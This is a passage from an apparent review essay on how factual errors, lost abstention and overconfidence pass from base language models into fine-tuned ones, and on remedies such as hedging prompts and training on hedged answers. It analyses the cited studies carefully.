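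Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, introduced the term "catastrophic inheritance" for the harm to adapted models caused by flaws in the pretraining data. They express this harm as a function of the pretraining data and method, the model, and the task data and method. The list is useful because it includes possible causes besides the base model, but it does not show how much each one matters. The work is a position paper that argues for a programme of research and reports no experiment on false facts.

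None of the seven real examples in its table shows a particular false statement passing from a base model into a task model. Two describe serious problems with harmful or biased images. One concerns an image generator whose training data included child abuse images, and the other an AI tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph.

Some of the results don't involve inheritance in the ordinary sense, in which a fine-tuned model keeps its base model's errors. Research shows that fine-tuning on ten examples can weaken a model's safety training, but the fine-tuning itself causes that damage. GPT-3.5's accuracy on medical questions dropped 18% in languages other than English. This may well reflect a shortage of such text in pretraining, but the comparison involves only one model.

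According to the table's security entry, fine-tuned models inherit at least 50% of the weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The text instead gives a probability of about 50% and attributes it to one earlier study. Even this more careful estimate doesn't apply to factual errors, because an attacker usually designs a hidden weakness to respond to an unusual trigger, which ordinary task data would rarely contain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, survival also depended on the kind of flaw. Planted false beliefs lasted through post-training, but a planted trigger for unsafe answers had no measurable effect on safety afterwards.

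The most relevant entry concerns wrong labels in pretraining data, such as a picture of a cat labelled as a dog. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which such labels always reduced accuracy on task data that differed from the training data. They also reduced accuracy on more familiar task data once more than 10% of the labels were wrong. A wrong label is a false statement about an image, so this is a case of factual errors in pretraining affecting later tasks. But the result concerns overall accuracy, and wrong labels can make a model worse at recognising animals in general without making it repeat any particular mistake it was trained on.

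## Errors and overconfidence that fine-tuning itself adds

A task model can be wrong on questions that its base model answered correctly. In the clinic case, the foundation model might have warned against combining the two drugs every time, and fine-tuning could still have changed the answer the nurse read to "Yes, she can take both."

### Telling added errors from inherited ones

Comparing the two models' answers and checking the task data narrows down where an error came from.

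| Base model's answer | Task model's answer | Same error in the task data? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Added, learned from the data |
| Right | Wrong | No | Added, a side effect of training |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | No | Inherited |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Yes | Unclear, since either source would be enough |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | No | Unclear: training changed the answer without correcting it |

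The overall error rate doesn't distinguish errors inherited from the base model from errors added by fine-tuning. In the invented field of 1,000 facts, suppose fine-tuning corrects 24 of the base model's 120 errors and adds 24 others. The error rate stays at 12%, although a fifth of the fine-tuned model's errors are new.

An investigator also needs several answers to each question. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly both before and after fine-tuning, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that a single answer from before will be right and a single answer from after will be wrong, which would look like an error added by fine-tuning.

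### Learning new facts at the cost of old ones

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether true but unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data cause errors on other questions. The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model without post-training, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model already knew, they collected 170 of its answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right.

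They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of examples that were the same size but had different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to then, the unknown examples had barely reduced accuracy. As training continued and the model learned them, its accuracy fell.

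The table shows the effect of fine-tuning on test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly. Each row is for a copy of the model fine-tuned on one kind of fact.

| How often the base model already got the training facts right | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only in some random samples | 95.0% | 73.5% |
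| Never | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning only on facts it didn't already know, the model got 44% of these questions wrong. Fine-tuning added these errors. The model can't have copied them from the task data, because the data were true.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to accuracy on the full test set:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × k − 8.3 × u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of all the fine-tuning examples. If half of the examples are unknown and the model learns them all, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by about 4.2 percentage points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from the fine-tuning data, so learning where obscure places are could cause errors about who founded a company.

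The experiment used only one model, and few developers would train for 50 passes over the data. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in three newer models: Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the smallest on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% within two passes, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Using low-rank adapters prevented little of the drop in accuracy.

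Ordinary fine-tuning data probably do less damage. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies, its accuracy on factual test questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. The loss is 7.4 points if measured from the best accuracy that any of their runs reached. A clinic's guidelines may contain more unfamiliar facts than Alpaca, so the risk of fine-tuning on them could lie anywhere between these results.

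### Why facts the model knew get lost

Even facts the model already knows can make poor training data. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that training on little-known facts leads to lower accuracy than training on well-known ones. Their explanation involves *attention*, the part of a transformer that sets how much each earlier word influences the next.

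Take the question "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" A model can answer from what it has learned about the name, or it can take a shortcut and name a common occupation, such as actor. Wallock was an actor, but he is obscure, so the word "occupation" does more than his name to predict the correct answer. Training then shifts attention from the name to the type of question. In a simplified transformer with one layer, Ghosal and colleagues prove that:

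change in attention to the name ∝ relevance of the name − relevance of the question type

"Relevance" measures how far each part of the question favours the correct answer over the model's current prediction. If the difference is negative, the model attends less to the name in every question of that type. It may then call a well-documented painter an actor, although the correct occupation is still in its weights.

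A test of this theory used two sets of training questions, one about famous subjects and one about obscure ones. The answers in both sets were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor". On test questions with other answers, accuracy was 44.5% after training on the famous subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. A Llama model trained on the famous subjects also attended more to names, as the theory predicts. However, both scores were well above the model's 20.1% without fine-tuning. The result shows that obscure facts are worse training data than famous ones, but not that they left the model worse than its base.

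Kaplan and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which new facts interfere with old ones about similar names. They taught a model which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. If the model had learned to guess, or had run out of room for facts, the codes should have reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

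They describe the interference with a model of memory in which each name has an internal vector k:

push on an old answer ∝ η × (k_new · k_old)

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the vectors of the two names are similar. The vector of a random code is less similar to Milan's, so the push is weaker. In a further test with 10,000 facts, the loss grew from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more similar to real ones. The experiment used only place names, but drug names often share endings, as those of many antifungals do, so new facts about one drug could plausibly disturb older facts about another.

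In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, learning about locations caused errors about founders, which interference between similar names doesn't easily explain. Another possible explanation is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, as work cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found.

An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues casts doubt on the attention shortcut too. When they trained only the attention layers, accuracy on well-known facts stayed at 93%. Training only the other main layers lowered it to 78%, as full training did. This suggests that shifts in attention were not the main cause of these losses. But the model with trained attention layers learned only 1% of the new facts, and Ghosal and colleagues' theory predicts that well-known facts are the hardest to suppress. Interference may therefore explain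 more of the errors on well-known facts, while the shortcut may explain more of the errors on facts the model knows only weakly.

### How unfamiliar examples shape guesses

Unfamiliar examples also affect answers to questions that the base model couldn't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a fine-tuned model answers such questions with a "blind guess". The guess is the same mix of answers for every such question, the one that would have given the lowest average loss on the unfamiliar training examples.

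In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the correct answers were spread evenly over all four letters, the model's guesses were also spread evenly.

The same approach can teach a model to abstain. When Kang and colleagues relabelled unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. This effect depended on which questions were labelled. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model no longer abstained more often on unfamiliar ones.

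Gekhman and colleagues found a similar benefit. In one training set, half the examples were facts the model didn't know, and they replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". With training stopped at the best point, the new model answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right, compared with 43% for a model that answered everything. Across all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers from 57% to 22%.

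### Errors in training answers that another model wrote

Many developers use a large language model to write fine-tuning examples because human experts are expensive. This gives errors a second way to pass from one model to another. If the clinic's software firm had asked a different general model to write practice questions and answers about drugs, that model's mistakes would be in the task data. Fine-tuning could then teach the assistant those mistakes, even if its base model had the facts right.

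In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) describes fine-tuning Mistral 7B with a low-rank adapter to advise students who want to study abroad. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the 2,274 training conversations. Automatic checks covered their format and removed duplicates, but nobody checked the facts.

Hosen compared the fine-tuned model with its base on 50 held-out prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers were closer to Gemini's by automatic measures. Another language model, which wasn't told which model wrote each answer, preferred the base model's answer on 46% of prompts and the fine-tuned model's on 18%. It gave the two different accuracy scores on 18 prompts, and the base model scored higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of these against official sources and found four confident factual errors from the fine-tuned model and none from the base.

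In one case, the fine-tuned model wrongly told international students that they would be eligible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, after at least six months. International students generally aren't eligible, and their visas require them to buy private cover. The base model answered correctly. Hosen found that the training data included an answer by Gemini that students may be eligible after more than 12 months.

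The evidence for this route is direct but limited to four errors from one training run, which Hosen matched to the training data by type of mistake, not by wording. The Medicare match is close, although the waiting periods differ. In a much looser match, the model wrongly said that Harvard Medical School requires a general graduate admissions test, while the nearest training example gave invented requirements for a data science degree that doesn't exist there. In such cases the model may have learned to make up specific requirements without copying any particular claim, as Kang and colleagues' account would predict.

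A language model judged a random sample of 40 training answers and found clear factual errors in 11 (28%), or 16 (40%) counting less certain cases. With so many errors in the data, some very likely reached the fine-tuned model. But Hosen didn't compare the two models on topics where the training answers were right, which would best isolate the cause. If the fine-tuned model were also worse on those topics, these errors couldn't be the whole explanation.

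The audit also can't show how many errors the model inherited from Mistral. Hosen looked for errors where the accuracy scores differed, so he would probably have missed a mistake that both models made.

### Abstention before and after fine-tuning

An assistant that has learned to say "I don't know" can stop doing so after fine-tuning. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first checked that chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B abstained when asked about things they couldn't know. They then fine-tuned each model on three sets of new facts, two invented and one from 2025 news reports, and asked it unanswerable questions. People judged whether each reply admitted a lack of knowledge.

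After full fine-tuning, neither model ever said that it didn't know an answer, whichever facts it had learned. With ordinary low-rank adapters, the models said so in 0% to 15% of replies. For example, one question was whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025. The answer was Pope Francis, who died after Llama's training data ended. The original Llama said that it had no information. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, the fully trained version answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and the version with an adapter answered "Ringo Starr's".

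Shen and colleagues also compared the models' activations. Before fine-tuning, activations for invented topics were clearly separate from activations for facts the models had already learned. Afterwards the two overlapped, as if the models no longer distinguished questions they could answer from those they couldn't. The researchers had trained the models until they could reproduce the new facts almost perfectly, so lighter training might preserve more of the original behaviour.

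Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, measured this distinction by asking models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Fine-tuning on facts raised accuracy in all seven models they tested, but in six of them the yes-or-no judgement became worse at separating questions the model got right from those it got wrong. In Qwen2.5 3B, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. Some models became too cautious, while the larger Qwen models more often answered "yes" to questions they then got wrong.

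### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on facts it already knows, as Gekhman and colleagues recommend, can make it overconfident. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice science questions. When the model trained on questions it already knew, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising until it averaged more than 85% for both right and wrong answers. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. At step 600, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after training on unknown questions (AUROC 0.85) than after training on known ones (0.77).

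The training objective helps explain the difference. The loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. When p is 0.90, the loss is 0.105. Raising p to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.010, so training continues to increase the model's confidence even when its answer is already correct. This increase can carry over to other questions, including ones the model gets wrong.

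A developer who removes unfamiliar facts to prevent added errors may therefore end up with a more overconfident model. It's unclear how serious this conflict is, because Gekhman and colleagues didn't measure confidence. Removing known examples doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on one set of questions and got worse on another.

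The widest comparison is *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), which tested 12 confidence scores on six models and three tasks: translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. The paper reports that calibration got worse after fine-tuning in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. It measures calibration by how well the scores rank answers by quality, which is closer to discrimination.

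The even split is probably misleading because the paper seems to have counted high token entropy as a sign of confidence, when it is a sign of doubt. This would turn some improvements into losses and vice versa. High token probability does indicate confidence, and in the results the changes for probability and entropy are almost equal and opposite, such as +0.209 and −0.208 for one model on translation. Judged by token probability alone, ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. Some of this improvement may have come from the models learning to attempt the task.

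The experiment also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 100 to 2,000. When every model trained for the same number of steps, the number of examples made a significant difference in only 13 of the 216 combinations. There is little sign, then, that small datasets themselves affect the ranking of answers.

Token probabilities tended to rise during fine-tuning whether or not the answers improved. When asked if lightning ever strikes the same place twice, one model correctly said yes before fine-tuning, with a confidence score of 0.39. Afterwards it said no, with a score of 0.70. Fine-tuning added this error and gave it a high confidence score, but the score comes from token probabilities and doesn't measure whether the wording became firmer.

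### Stating an inherited error more firmly

Fine-tuning could remove the hedge from a false claim without changing the claim itself. If the clinic's data never mention the two drugs together, training has little direct effect on the claim. But "I'm not sure, but" could open almost any answer. If every example answer starts without a hedge, giving this opening more probability leaves less for the example answers and raises the loss, so each training step makes the hedge rarer. Opening words depend largely on the form of the question, so the model can also lose the hedge when it answers questions about drugs that the data don't cover.

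Suppose the base model hedges half of its false answers about the two drugs, and fine-tuning divides the odds of a hedge by 50. The assistant then hedges about 2% of its false answers. Its answers might still vary as much as the base model's did, but the nurse would rarely see a hedge that signals this.

No study appears to have measured whether fine-tuning changes how confidently a model words the errors it inherits. Shen et al. come close, but they tested questions that the original models declined to answer, so the false answers were new. Hosen counted refusals and hedged non-answers together and found two in 50 replies from the base model and one in 50 from the fine-tuned model, too few to show a change. Fu et al. and Wang et al. measured confidence through probabilities, but did not follow particular errors or rate the wording.

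Researchers could test directly whether fine-tuning on answers without hedges makes a model overconfident. They would start with questions that a base model gets wrong, some with a hedge and some without, and fine-tune two copies of the model on the same facts, none of which concern those questions. One copy would see only answers without hedges, while the other would see hedges wherever the base model's repeated answers varied. They would then ask all three models each question many times and have readers rate how certain the replies sound. If both copies kept the errors but only the one trained without hedges stated them more firmly than the base model, the missing hedges would be the cause.

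## Shared errors among released models

Training matched pairs of models is expensive, but anyone can question the many models already released. If base models' errors survive fine-tuning, models fine-tuned from the same base should share more wrong answers than unrelated models do. Researchers have found this pattern, but they didn't control the models' training, so they also have to rule out other reasons for the agreement.

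### Agreement on wrong answers

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each, and both are wrong on 200 of them. If they chose among the three wrong options at random, they would pick the same one about 67 times. If they pick the same one 120 times, they agree on 60% of their joint errors, against 33% by chance. This measure leaves out questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being correct.

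*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards. On the one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%.

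When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were related. In the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 8 percentage points higher for models with the same architecture and about 7 points higher for models from the same developer, after adjusting for size and accuracy. On Helm, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the vision model having been built from a related language-only model.

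The result for the Llama pair is consistent with inheritance, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuning on a clinic's documents, because adding the ability to process images doesn't necessarily change how a model answers text questions. The 8 points for architecture aren't an estimate of inheritance, because two developers can use the same architecture and train separate models from scratch.

On HELM, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer for how often two models gave the same wrong answer. When both models were wrong, they agreed about 14 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points more often if they had the same developer. Accurate models from different companies can therefore make very similar errors.

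### Tempting wrong answers

The 33% baseline assumes that all three wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true. Suppose models that miss a question choose one wrong option 75% of the time, another 15% and the third 10%. Two such models choosing independently would agree about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²). This equals the Helm average, although neither model inherited anything from the other.

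*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the paper attributes many of these errors to attractive wrong options. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. However, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

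Models may choose the same wrong option because they trained on similar text or because the question is misleading. A mistake in the answer key would also produce agreement, since every model that gave the true answer would be marked wrong for the same choice. This might explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models, because they make fewer real errors and mistakes in the key therefore make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

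Models can also repeat these shared errors consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. It measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. When models from both companies gave the same wrong answer, confidence averaged about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, but a check only for inconsistent answers would miss errors like these.

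Models can also agree because they favour the same answer letter when guessing. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options and found such a preference among 24 models, but the effect depended on one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The preference therefore probably explains little of the agreement among larger models.

Models also share errors when they answer without a set of options. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined Rust code and found that 55% of the non-existent modules that models named came from more than one model, compared with 25% for other kinds of invented code. The paper suggests that gaps in the pretraining data lead different models to similar confusions, which wouldn't require a common base model.

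Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of similarity between models from the tendency of some questions to draw the same wrong answer from many models. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide, and counted only agreement beyond that estimate. They also measured how similar the two models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts were, by testing how much smaller the replies became when compressed together rather than separately.

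Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The average correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was modest, at −0.22. So some shared errors depend on the models as well as the questions. But similar writing can come from similar weights, post-training, prompts or settings, so a shared base model is only one possible cause.

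### Average error rates across tasks

The Stanford report's homogenization thesis predicts that fine-tuned models inherit a foundation model's defects. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) set out to measure how far this happens. In the relevant part of the study, they fine-tuned eight image models on four tasks, such as classifying satellite photographs and items of clothing, and eight language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four text tasks, such as judging whether financial news was positive.

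They recorded one average error rate for each combination of foundation model and task, then tested whether the error rates on one task rose and fell with those on another. Invented figures show how this works:

| Foundation model | Errors on satellite photographs | Errors on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% |
| B | 20% | 25% |
| C | 30% | 35% |

The correlation between the two columns is 1, and Model C is evidently a poor starting point for both tasks. But one of its task models may mistake rivers for roads while the other mistakes shirts for coats, and neither mistake could have come from the other task. Li and colleagues didn't compare C's own answers with its task models' answers to the same questions, which they would have needed to do to show that C passed on a particular error.

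The real results for images resembled the invented ones. Models built on VGG16 or VGG19 had lower error rates than those built on ResNet50 or ResNet101 on every image task. Error rates on three of the text tasks also rose and fell together, while those for sorting news by subject followed a different pattern. Each correlation is based on only eight foundation models. The results support choosing a good foundation model, but not the paper's broader statement that errors in foundation models propagate through fine-tuning.

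The same study also suggests that models' shared errors may have causes other than a common base. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the eight language models on the same financial news, the models' errors on individual test items were widely correlated even though each had a different base. The shared task data, similar designs or the difficulty of certain items could have caused this.

### Model families and hard questions

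*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models from eight families of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On VQAv2, a set of 20,001 questions, the accuracy scores of two models on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the models were from the same family and 0.53 if they were from different families. The gap was similar on two other question sets, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.46 on one and 0.73 and 0.58 on the other.

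Differences in question difficulty alone can produce much of this correlation. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance for each hard one. Even if the models' mistakes on each question are independent, their question-by-question scores have a correlation of 0.375 across the whole test. Bugaud's figure for models from different families may therefore reflect little more than difficulty. The gap of about 0.14 between related and unrelated pairs is better evidence of a family effect.

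That gap still has several possible causes. Only 15 of the 136 pairs were within a family, and ten of these were among five versions of Qwen2.5-VL, some of which had received further training. Another pair was two versions of Molmo2 8B with different prompts. Bugaud also correlated correctness scores, so two models could raise the correlation by giving different wrong answers to the same question.

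A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean many fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often pairs of models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (rho), then:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

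Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept is 9.8%. Replacing one with a less closely related model, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, lowers that share to 8.2%. If the replacement is also less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, the share rises to 9.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues found results close to this when they probed the models' activations. Choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rates in written answers may differ, because the probes read activations, not text.

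### Forecasts from three developers

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found strongly correlated errors among models with no known common base. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of events in 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77.

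This measure makes the models look more alike than they are, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose two models give random, unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each model's forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Real forecasts aren't random, so this example doesn't show how much of the 0.77 comes from the shared outcomes. A better test would compare the two models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

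All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is firmer evidence of a shared bias. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architectures as possible causes, but can't separate them. Across five subjects, the models' bias had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters on Metaculus before ChatGPT's release. On technology questions, both people and models overestimated by about 25 points. This fits the idea that the models learned common human misjudgements from similar text, but five subjects are too few to establish it.

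### Medical models and their bases

Comparing a specialised model with its own base is closer to the clinic case. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested MedGemma 4B, a medical model that Google adapted from Gemma 3, against the general Gemma 3 4B. Both answered 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam three times, and the most common answer counted. The published totals give the following breakdown:

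| | MedGemma right | MedGemma wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma right | 447 | 144 |
| Gemma wrong | 231 | 451 |

Gemma missed 682 questions, and MedGemma answered about a third of those correctly. MedGemma missed 595 questions in total. Gemma got 144 of these (about 24%) right, so MedGemma can't have inherited those errors from the general model as tested. It could have inherited the other 451 (76%), which both models missed. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would both have missed only about 319 questions.

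The excess shows that the models tend to fail on the same questions, but hard questions would produce some overlap between any two models. The totals also don't show whether the models chose the same wrong option. If MedGemma chose at random among the three wrong options, it would match Gemma on about 150 of the 451, but if it kept all of Gemma's errors unchanged, it would match on all of them. Buskila has released the individual answers, so other researchers could count the matches. They would still need to check MedGemma's training data for the same mistakes.

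Most comparisons report only accuracy. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models against the exact models they came from. One of the medical models, Meditron, had trained on research articles and, like the clinic's assistant, on clinical guidelines. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models did significantly better than their base models in 27% of comparisons and significantly worse in 57%.

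Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits only the medical model can make it look better than its base when it isn't. In their earlier paper, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), only two of seven medical models significantly outperformed their bases in each setting, so training on additional medical text evidently doesn't guarantee fewer errors. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that a medical model inherited its base's errors, since the training may have corrected some errors and added as many new ones.

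Newer medical models have done better. In *MeditronFO* (2026), medical fine-tuning raised average exam scores significantly for three of six models, by 3.3 to 5.3 percentage points, and made no significant difference for the others. *Medmarks* (2026) reports gains for recent medical models on most of its health datasets. One of them, Baichuan-M2, had an average win rate of 0.552, compared with 0.500 for its base. Medical training isn't the only difference between the two, because Baichuan-M2 reasons in writing before it answers and its base doesn't.

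Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses knowledge it keeps. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about medical terms. According to the paper's analysis, fine-tuning had put too much weight on components that respond to jargon but hadn't reorganised the model's internal knowledge. Fine-tuning might therefore make a model more confident in an error it inherited, although the study didn't trace individual errors from one model to the other.

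Derived models also resemble their base models internally. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scored attention heads on how well they register whether a statement is true to a supplied text. The scores were highly correlated between base models and the models derived from them, including some that had learned to process images. Fine-tuning also changed the weights of these heads very little. This result makes inherited errors more plausible but doesn't demonstrate any, because a model can keep the mechanism for checking a statement against a text without keeping a false belief.

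### Tracing an error in a commercial product

Errors in commercial products are harder to trace. Companies often don't disclose which model and version a product uses or what data they fine-tuned it on, so outsiders can't compare it with its base model. Instructions in the product's prompt or a passage it retrieved could also have caused the error.

On the Helm leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, both commercial models, were each wrong on about 22% of the 14,042 questions, or roughly 3,090. They chose the same wrong option on all but about four of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models. Tempting wrong options can hardly explain such a close match. The models might have a common origin, or the leaderboard might have recorded one model's answers under both names, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

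## Trials of remedies

Researchers can seldom tell from a finished model's answers why it sounds too sure or where its errors came from. Trials of remedies give better evidence because researchers change one thing and measure the effect. If a new instruction brings back hedges, for example, the model must already have been able to hedge. But a remedy can work without removing the cause. A second program could add "probably" to a model's answers regardless of why the model had left it out.

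### Asking a model to judge its own certainty

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. *MetaFaith* tested 16 models on 10 sets of questions. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average faithfulness scores (cMFG) ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the range to only 0.50–0.62, even with the best of several wordings chosen for each model and question set.

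The researchers then had another language model write a standing instruction for each conversation. The instruction described the answering model as good at judging its own certainty and gave examples of hedged language. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.75 with this instruction, compared with 0.57 with a plain request to hedge, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.53 to about 0.73. Accuracy stayed much the same. The weights hadn't changed, so these models already had some signal of doubt and the words to express it, but didn't use them by default.

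Four models still achieved roughly half to three-quarters of the gain when the researchers removed the description of good self-judgement, which the paper calls crucial, and kept the examples of hedged language. Reflection alone doesn't seem to be enough, either. An older prompting method, which has a model gather facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence, lowered faithfulness to between 0.17 and 0.29, though that method has a different goal, which is to match confidence to correctness.

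A model can get a high cMFG score by hedging every answer equally. Suppose it calls every answer "possible", which readers take to mean 50%. If its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between wording and confidence is 0.25, so its cMFG is 0.75. That would match GPT-4o mini's best result, though the hedges would not help readers decide which answers to check. The scores alone therefore can't show how far the *MetaFaith* prompts led models to hedge the answers they were less confident in.

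### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Eikema and colleagues trained models to hedge, using the models' own answers as data. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample an answer to a question. The researchers took ten for each of 5,654 PopQA questions.
2. Split the answer into separate claims. They skipped this step in practice because nearly all the answers made only one.
3. Measure the model's confidence in the claim as the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it.
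4. Choose a hedge that people understand as roughly that probability, and have a second language model work it into the claim. Confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 becomes "likely", for example, and anything above 0.90 becomes "certain".
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on the new answers. Suppose six of the ten answers say that someone was born in 1961, three say 1962 and one says 1963. Each 1961 answer agrees with five of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.56 and it becomes "likely". Each 1962 answer agrees with two of the other nine (0.22) and becomes "unlikely". The 1963 answer agrees with none and becomes "impossible".

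This training raised the cMFG of OLMo2 13B on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78. Prompting the untrained model to hedge reached only 0.58. The trained model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. It used the whole range of phrases, so uniform hedging can't explain these results. For example, it said that Woody Allen was "very likely" the director of one film and called its own suggestion for another "unlikely".

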